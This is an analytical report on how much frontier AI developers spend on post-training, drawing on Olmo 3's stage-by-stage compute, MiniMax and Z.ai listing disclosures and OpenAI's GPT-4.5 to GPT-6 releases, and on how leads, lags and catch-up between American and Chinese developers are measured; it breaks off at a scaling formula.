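# Post-training spending and timing at frontier AI developers, and how head starts turn into leads

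## What post-training is and how a lead is measured

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. The earlier stage, pretraining, has traditionally taken most of the computing and gives the model its knowledge. Post-training teaches the model to use that knowledge to answer questions, write working code or complete long tasks. For some years it was a fairly cheap finishing step. That changed after September 2024, when the American company OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models. OpenAI had trained it by trial and error on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Other leading developers in the United States and China followed, and more money, chips and expert labour went into post-training.

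This report covers how much frontier AI developers spend on post-training, when each of them started, what turns that spending into a better model than a rival's, and how fast the rival, usually a Chinese developer behind an American one, closes the gap. Developers publish little about any of this. Some figures come from company disclosures and some from the press. Many are outsiders' estimates or forecasting model outputs, and those deserve more caution.

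### One model, stage by stage

The big companies don't publish their training recipes, so the clearest view comes from a smaller model. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that releases its data and code along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were built, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the computing used in each stage. The example here is the larger reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts).

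In pretraining, the team trained the model to predict each next token in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. A token is a word or a piece of one. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Pretraining and two short follow-on stages, one on higher-quality text and one on long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

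Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training in the same way on a much smaller set of worked examples, each a request with a good answer. The Olmo team used about 2.25 million. Developers can pay people to write these examples, but the Olmo team took requests mostly from public collections and had other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, write the answers and the reasoning that leads to them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

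The next stage is training on preferences. In the classic form, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare several answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would pick, and training then pushes the main model towards answers that score well. The human comparisons are the expensive part. Olmo's team built 200,000 pairs without them by taking one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, and treating the first as better. The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the better one. Training a small test model on the better answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer those answers over the worse ones raised the score to 72.9.

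According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Olmo's results give some reason to keep this stage. The smaller model averaged 74.1 after all three post-training stages and 71.9 without preference training, though each figure comes from a single run.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at developers and the startups that supply them, describe the RL environment as the actions the model can take plus the software that responds to those actions. It might be a code repository with a known bug or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction and a grader to the environment. People write the tasks and make sure that a model cannot earn a high score without solving them.

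Olmo's RL stage drew on about 105,000 tasks. A program compares math answers with a reference answer, runs tests on code, and checks that responses meet every exact constraint in a request. For open conversation, another language model scores the response between 0 and 1.

The model learns from the differences between attempts at the same task. In the method that Olmo's team used, each attempt counts as its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so training makes the successes more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt counts zero, and the model learns nothing from the computing used to produce them.

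RL tasks therefore have to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. SFT comes first for the same reason, because RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* puts it. SFT needs only one good example per task, so it is easier to use when a reliable grader is hard to build.

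The table shows how many GPU-hours each stage of the 32-billion-parameter Think model used. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The counts come from Morrison and colleagues.

| Stage | Material | Source of the right answer or score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of text | The text itself | 1,050,300 |
| Follow-on stages | 300 billion tokens of selected text and long documents | The text itself | 52,600 |
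| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million worked examples | Other models, with filters for bad answers | 18,100 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | A strong model paired with a weak one | 700 |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 tasks | Checking programs and a judge model | 95,900 |

Post-training accounts for a little over 9 percent of these GPU-hours, and RL makes up about five-sixths of that. Post-training's share here is no guide to its share at the leading companies. Olmo's team stopped RL because it lacked the computing power to continue. The team had run RL for another three weeks after the first release, and performance had still not levelled off when they stopped.

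### Why reinforcement learning uses chips badly

Most of the computing in RL goes into producing attempts, which engineers call rollouts. Generating rollouts took 87 percent of the energy used in Olmo 3 Think's own post-training after SFT. *TAILROLL* (2026) puts generation at 50 to 76 percent of the time in each training step, and the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites shares above 90 percent where answers are long.

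In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once. When a model writes an answer, it must produce token 500 before it can compute token 501, and the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on generation speed.

Chips also spend time waiting, because answers vary enormously in length and a few long ones hold up everything else if the update needs the whole batch. In the runs that *BatchGen* (2026) analyses, the last eight or fewer answers took 30 to 80 percent of generation time, while most chips were idle or nearly idle.

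Good engineering recovers some of this. Olmo's attempts averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. Holding every slot open until the longest attempt finished would have wasted up to 54 percent of the generating capacity, so the team refilled each slot as soon as it came free. Later software improvements let them repeat a 15-day RL run of the smaller model in 6 days, with similar results. Two developers with the same chips can therefore get quite different amounts of RL out of them. Even after this work, a typical step in one of Olmo's main runs took 1,000 seconds, and updating the model took only 125 of them.

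Engineers express the loss as utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that a job uses. Olmo's pretraining reached 41 to 43 percent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT at the companies they study. For RL they assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The two RL ranges differ enough to change a cost estimate, but both are lower than the range for pretraining. At 5 percent utilisation, a dollar of RL buys a quarter of the calculations that a dollar of pretraining buys at 20 percent, so post-training makes up a larger share of a budget in dollars than in calculations.

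### Three budgets

The cost of a model can refer to three budgets. The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that directly produced the released model. Research compute is all the computing used to develop models, including final runs, experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models that are never released. Inference, the computing used to serve customers, is a separate cost that rises with use.

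Olmo shows how much the first two budgets can differ. The final runs for the whole model family took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and development took another 6.85 million, or 82 percent of the combined total. Synthetic data took a further 4.9 million hours on a less powerful type of chip. At $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, the final runs cost about $3 million, and the runs plus development cost about $16.7 million.

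Post-training was especially heavy on experiments, with its stages taking between 10 and 34 hours of trials for every hour in a final run, compared with roughly two in pretraining. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb of 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Commercial developers seem to follow this pattern too. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies.

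This matters for leads because developers use so much research compute to find out what works. A follower who can learn that from a publication, or by studying the leader's model, may skip much of the search and pay for little more than the final run.

Research and serving are harder to separate than they look in a developer's accounts. Generating attempts for RL is the same kind of work as answering customers, and *ROSE* (2026) presents a system for generating them on chips meant for serving. Knowing a developer's total stock of chips is therefore not enough to tell how much of it goes to research.

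### Gap, lag and catching up

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical AI developers. Every six months, someone scores each developer's best model on a common scale. Alder's model scores 100 in month 0.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Capability gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 103 | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 109 | 103 | 6 | 6 |
| 18 | 118 | 109 | 9 | 6 |
| 24 | 130 | 118 | 12 | 6 |
| 30 | 142 | 136 | 6 | 3 |

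The capability gap is the difference between Alder's and Birch's scores on the same date. The lag is the time since Alder reached Birch's current score. In month 24 Birch scores 118, which Alder reached in month 18, so Birch has a six-month lag and Alder has a six-month lead. Until then the lag stays at six months, because Birch repeats Alder's path six months later. The gap still quadruples, because Alder is speeding up and gains more points in each successive six months.

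A lag of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, found that the best models gained 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A seven-month lag amounts to 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

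Gap and lag can move in opposite directions. If Birch had scored 120 in month 24, the lag would have shrunk from six months to five, because Alder passed 120 in month 19, assuming steady progress between scoring dates. But the gap would have grown from 9 points to 10. A commentator who reported that Birch was catching up and one who reported that it was falling behind could both be correct. Lag has the advantage of depending less on the scale. Stretching the top of the scale widens the gap but doesn't change the date when Alder passed Birch's present level.

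A head start, by contrast, is how much earlier one developer began or released a kind of training than another. If Alder released its first model with large-scale RL in month 5 and Birch did so in month 9, Alder had a four-month head start in RL. Birch's lag was longer, at six months throughout, perhaps because it also had fewer chips or a weaker pretrained model to build on.

The catch-up rate is how many months the follower's lag shrinks per year. Birch's rate is zero up to month 24. Over the next half-year, its lag falls from six months to three, a rate of six months per year. If both developers kept their pace, Birch would catch up in month 36.

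Catch-up time is how long Birch would need to reach Alder's current level if Alder stopped today. In month 30 the gap is 6 points and Birch is gaining 3 a month, so it would need two months. The estimate would have been harder to make in month 24 because it depended on the pace assumed. Birch would have needed eight months to reach Alder's 130 at its pace over the previous half-year, six if it followed Alder's own path, and four at the pace it went on to achieve. Birch might also have slowed down once Alder stopped, if part of its progress came from copying Alder's work. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the lag backward-looking and catch-up time a forward-looking forecast with more uncertainty.

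Even measuring the lag takes some judgment, because scores jump from one release to the next. Suppose Birch releases a model in month 22 that scores 112. Alder's nearest models scored 109 in month 12 and 118 in month 18, so the lag is ten months measured from the lower-scoring model and four from the higher. Drawing a straight line between the two scores gives a lag of eight months. scaling01 prefers to compare trends fitted to each developer's releases, which smooths out the jumps but can hide a real change of pace.

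The measured lag also depends on how uncertainty in the scores is treated. Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure counts a model as caught up once its score is no longer clearly lower than the leader's, given the margin of error. If its best estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the same data give a lag of six months.

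## How OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spend their research compute

In January 2026, two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Their listing documents disclosed how much they spend on research compute, which AI companies rarely publish. Denain and Wu estimated what it had cost to train the two companies' released models and compared that with the disclosed totals. They then compared the results with a similar estimate for OpenAI.

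| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Final runs, share | Final runs, dollars | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion (estimated) | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

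The shares are Denain and Wu's estimates, and the last two columns convert them to dollars. "Everything else", which includes experiments and unreleased models, made up more than three-quarters of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

### How solid the totals are

OpenAI's total is the least certain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread a larger cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion. It added this to the training compute for a total of $5 billion, because outsiders don't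 know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8 percent.

The Chinese totals come from the companies themselves, but they are also imperfect. Z.ai's figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware the company owns, so its true research spending is somewhat higher and the final run's share of it somewhat lower.

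MiniMax's figure may cover the wrong period. In a separate breakdown of the same listing documents, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give a smaller figure for a full year that includes those nine months, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. If the nine-month figure is right, and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the remaining quarter, its total for the year was about $189 million and its final-run share was about 17 percent. For Z.ai, the breakdown lists $183 million in the first half of 2025, which fits Denain and Wu's figure only if Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next.

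### From operations to dollars

Developers seldom publish what a final run cost. Denain and Wu started from estimates of how many arithmetic operations went into training each model, and converted them with this formula:

*cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. They made an exception for MiniMax-M2, which the company trained with faster, less precise arithmetic. For example, at 25 percent utilisation, each H800 performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore need 1.1 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $2.2 million.

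The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu used prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the 15 to 35 percent utilisation they assume for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. If all the operations were RL, it would cost $2.1 million to $17 million at the 5 to 20 percent utilisation in their main text, or $4.2 million to $84 million at the 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The method is therefore least precise for RL, which has been a growing part of training.

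Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times to carry this uncertainty through to the final shares. Each time, they drew a utilisation and a price at random, mostly from within these ranges, and also drew the number of operations for any model whose developer had published too little about it. They used the same utilisation and price for every model in a run, assuming that both depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Separate draws would have made the total look more precise than it is, because an overestimate for one model would often cancel an underestimate for another.

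Companies pay for a model's development months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released in a period starting one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 to its releases in calendar year 2025.

With only a year of releases per company, one big model can determine the result. For OpenAI that model is GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Epoch AI estimated its cost by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. A middle case of 65,000 chips for 120 days, at $2 per chip-hour, comes to about $375 million, more than three-quarters of the cost of all OpenAI's final runs in the period. Without GPT-4.5, OpenAI's final-run share would have been about 2 percent.

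For MiniMax it is Hailuo 02, a video generator. MiniMax disclosed little about its training, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. They put the $18 million at about 40 percent of the company's training compute, though it is more than half of the $32 million in the table. The mismatch may be because medians from a simulation don't have to add up.

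Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu point out that this understates the share, because it removes video from the final runs but leaves video research in the total. If a third of MiniMax's research compute also went to video, the share for its other models would be about 18 percent.

### How much of it was post-training

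Final runs include post-training, so the final-run figures are upper bounds on post-training spending. OpenAI spent at most about $480 million on post-training the models it released in this period, MiniMax $32 million and Z.ai $27 million.

OpenAI's actual figure was probably far below the ceiling, since GPT-4.5 accounted for most of that ceiling. For o1 and the other early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used to train the underlying model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. If GPT-4o took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range, post-training one reasoning model on top of it would have cost between $1 million and $34 million at 10 percent utilisation and $2 an hour. Even $34 million is less than 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

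Post-training could still have been a substantial part of the budget, despite its small share of the final runs. The other $4.5 billion includes post-training experiments and synthetic data, and OpenAI has not said how much went to them. If OpenAI ran 10 to 34 hours of trials per hour of final run, as the Olmo team did, $34 million of final post-training would have come with $340 million to $1.2 billion of trials, and post-training would have taken 7 to 24 percent of research compute. This is only an illustration, because Olmo is a much smaller project and OpenAI may work quite differently.

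Shares of spending also differ from shares of computing. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs reached 30 percent utilisation and everything else reached 15 percent, final runs that took 10 percent of the money would account for 18 percent of the operations. None of these totals includes what developers pay for training tasks and expert labour.

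### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If followers can skip part of the leader's search, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu tested this prediction on OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

MiniMax's 22.6 percent, compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent, fits the prediction. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to use as training data. Z.ai's 12.3 percent is too close to OpenAI's figure to support the prediction. Denain and Wu concluded that three data points with wide margins of error could not settle the question.

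The evidence may be even weaker than that. MiniMax's share falls to about 17 percent if its spending figure covers only nine months, and to between 12 and 18 percent without video. But without GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's figures for the year, both Chinese companies easily fit the prediction.

The ratio is also an indirect test of whether a follower reaches a given level of capability for less money overall, which is what matters for a lead. A follower that skips some experiments might spend the savings on others, and its final-run share would stay the same. A direct test would require adding up everything each developer spent on research before it reached the same score, and a single year of spending per company isn't enough for that.

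There is some indirect support for the idea in a simple model of AI research that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

Software progress here means improvement from better ideas rather than from more chips in the final run. It requires both ideas and the compute to test them. MiniMax had a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's research compute. If it had the same labour as OpenAI, it would make software progress at a fifth of the speed, and if nothing else drove progress, it would fall nearly ten months further behind every year.

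Chinese models have instead stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. That is hard to explain if followers have to discover everything for themselves, but it doesn't prove that they save on experiments. MiniMax is one of the smaller Chinese developers, and Tadepalli applies the formula to changes within one company, Anthropic, rather than to a 35-fold difference between two companies.

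### Compute spending since 2024

The leading American developers now spend several times as much on compute as OpenAI did in 2024. The table gives their total compute spending, including the cost of serving customers.

| Developer | Period | Total compute | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion | Estimated from press reports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $16 billion | Reported by the press |
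| OpenAI | 2026 | About $50 billion | Expected, from an executive's testimony |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | Estimated from press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Disclosed |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Published by Epoch AI |

The later OpenAI figures appear in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the expected $50 billion comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's half-year figure comes from the share prospectus it filed in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.3 billion for the same half of 2025, so the expense nearly quadrupled in a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found similar annual growth since 2023, when the figure was $433 million,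 and estimated that OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

Some of that increase came from higher prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented under short-term commitments. The company acknowledges in its updated prospectus that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About half of its compute bill for the quarter was therefore at the higher rates, and its computing power grew by less than its spending. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026)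 reports that the company expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure.

OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending in 2025. Spending grew about 2.4 times, while computing power grew roughly fourfold, from the equivalent of 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI. Part of the difference arose because newer chips provide more computing power for the same money, and part because capacity that comes online late in the year adds little to that year's spending.

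Anthropic's total includes serving costs that OpenAI's pre-2026 figures leave out. Both companies sell access to their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic may not be able to switch that capacity to research.

Total compute spending has become a poorer guide to spending on research compute. In 2024, research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute budget. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research, a little over half of the $16 billion total. Epoch AI estimates that research made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai have far fewer customers to serve, and research took 79 percent of MiniMax's compute spending and 95 percent of Z.ai's in the periods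 Epoch AI covers. Comparing total compute spending therefore overstates the American companies' lead in research compute, although that lead is still large.

None of these figures has a separate line for post-training. The most detailed come from MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents, which make it possible to separate research compute from serving costs, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate the final runs. The compute figures that EconoTimes, Rijo and Nolan report from Anthropic's prospectus are not divided by stage of training. Anthropic has argued that the public needs to know more about how developers use their compute. In September 2026, it proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking AI development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and published a snapshot of its own allocation.

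## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: the move of training compute into post-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but very likely took less compute to train. No earlier GPT had used less training compute than its predecessor, and each new whole-number version had used about 100 times more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the break to a change of strategy. OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because that improved performance more than further pretraining.

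The comparison counts only final training runs. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's research compute was growing quickly in 2025. OpenAI raised pretraining about tenfold over GPT-4 to make GPT-4.5 but soon "quietly retired" it, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

### Why OpenAI post-trained a smaller model

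Before September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so scaling up post-training took much less additional compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining and 1 unit of post-training, tripling the pretraining takes another 200 units, while tripling the post-training takes another 2. Epoch AI judges that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining.

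Epoch AI also estimates that these techniques let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model built with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one built with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

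Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to give GPT-4.5 the same post-training. RL requires a model to attempt each task many times, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and developers need many experiments to find which tasks and settings work. Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that tasks in which a model operates a computer often run for several hours and give a reward only at the end. This slows each round of training further and gives the model a weaker signal.

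Good training tasks were also scarce. Patel and AJ describe one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen model that used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. Each question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability, and the set had to cover a broad range of subjects. Finding such questions takes a lot of compute because developers have to generate many candidates and test them on the model. By mid-2025, developers were also recruiting people with science doctorates to write questions.

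Meanwhile, rivals were releasing models, and Anthropic's had consistently beaten OpenAI's at coding. Many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

This is outsiders' reasoning, not OpenAI's own account, and a shortage of chips may explain part of the change. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Josh You, who calculates that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year and considers that unrealistic. Even a three-year cycle would require nearly fivefold annual growth. Limited capacity could explain why OpenAI didn't train a model far larger than GPT-4.5 in 2025, but not why GPT-5 was smaller, since OpenAI had already found enough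 chips for GPT-4.5.

### GPT-6 and the return of large pretraining runs

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute had been growing much faster than pretraining compute, but it could do so without greatly increasing the total only while it was a small share of it. Epoch AI expected that growth to last not much more than another year, after which developers would have to increase total training compute again. OpenAI was already building the data centres to do so.

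OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, said the company pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The report also describes Astra as OpenAI's largest training project so far.

The prediction therefore almost certainly held, although OpenAI reported the number of chips rather than the number of operations. A middle case within Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 65,000 H100 chips running for 120 days, or 7.8 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do that much computation in 78 days even if its chips were no faster than H100s.

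Clark's figure covers only pretraining, so post-training's share of GPT-6 could have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how large each one was. An even bigger pretraining run may follow. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes a July 2026 memo in which the research firm SemiAnalysis described a much larger OpenAI model, codenamed Doug, as actively under way.

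### How large post-training became

The table compares post-training compute with pretraining compute. Several figures cover only RL, so they exclude supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

| Date | Model | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | Most language models | About 1% | Estimated |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% (RL only) | Disclosed |
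| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% (RL only) | Estimated |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Unknown, but ten times o1's RL | Disclosed in a chart |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% (RL only) | Estimated from disclosed chip-hours |
| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% (RL only) | Estimated |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | About 100% (RL only) | Disclosed in a chart |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 Think | A little over 9% | Disclosed |
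| Early 2026 | Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Disclosed |
| May 2026 | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | Up to about 570% | From press readings of a company chart |

The estimates for R1, Nemotron and Phi-4 come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025). Its estimate for R1's RL, about 6 × 10²³ operations, is probably too high. DeepSeek later reported using 100,000 H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, a sister model. Even at the chip's full theoretical speed, that is only 3.6 × 10²³ operations, and real RL runs fall far short of full speed. The estimate could still be right if R1's own RL run was much longer, but the disclosed 3.75 percent is safer to use.

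Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4 on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so both models needed little RL. Nemotron still scored about as well as R1 and o1. The amount of RL used to train a model is therefore a poor measure of how well it reasons, especially when a follower has access to a stronger model's output.

The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart in xAI's launch video, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes. Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025 that RL probably did not yet match pretraining at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but was not far off.

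Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, has disclosed more than most developers. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads Cursor's chart as giving 85 percent of the total compute to Cursor's own training and 7.5 percent each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) also reports the 85 percent. That makes Cursor's part 5.7 times as large as Moonshot's. Part of Cursor's 85 percent went to further pretraining on code, so the post-training figure in the table is an upper limit. Cursor's ratios are also a weak guide to those of a company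 like OpenAI, which has to build its own base model and train it for much more than coding.

Post-training could grow this fast because it started so small. If RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only 9 percent to total training compute. The next tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and adds 82 percent to the total. A third tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

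Epoch AI used similar reasoning in 2025 to forecast when the fast growth in RL compute would end. OpenAI had scaled RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. At that pace, RL compute would match the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to theirs, roughly fourfold a year. Grok 4 reached parity sooner, by xAI's account. OpenAI's return to heavy pretraining is consistent with the forecast, though it doesn't show when OpenAI's RL reached that size.

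### Shorter intervals between releases

A developer that post-trains an existing base model can skip months of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's pretraining run lasted between three and five and a half months. Patel and AJ add that RL can continue after a release, so a developer can ship a model, keep training it and ship it again. DeepSeek did this with R1, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times under the same name.

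OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4. The first version of o1 followed in September 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, at intervals of four, seven and four months. SemiAnalysis believes that all three reasoning releases built on base models from the GPT-4o period. OpenAI has never confirmed this, according to 机器之心.

The evidence from Cursor is clearer because the company names its base models. Composer 1 came out in October 2025, and Composer 1.5 followed a few months later on the same base. Composer 2 appeared in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 on 18 May, both built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The two months between those releases are shorter than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of how long GPT-4.5's pretraining run took.

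OpenAI's releases came closer together again after GPT-6 Astra. *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (OpenAI, 2 October 2026) already links to the announcement of GPT-6.1 Sol, and Epoch AI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The gaps between these releases were too short for a training run as long as GPT-4.5's, though OpenAI could have been pretraining another model in parallel.

Reusing a base also helps latecomers. Cursor, an American company, entered the market without having pretrained a frontier model, and built Composer 2.5 on a Chinese model. It came close to the American leaders, but only in coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the coding agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both at high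 reasoning settings.

Cursor, by contrast, is now moving toward training its own base model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a much larger model that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Post-training got Cursor to market quickly, but the company evidently expects to gain more from a better base model.

### What more RL compute buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems for testing and fitted this curve to the results:

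*R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*

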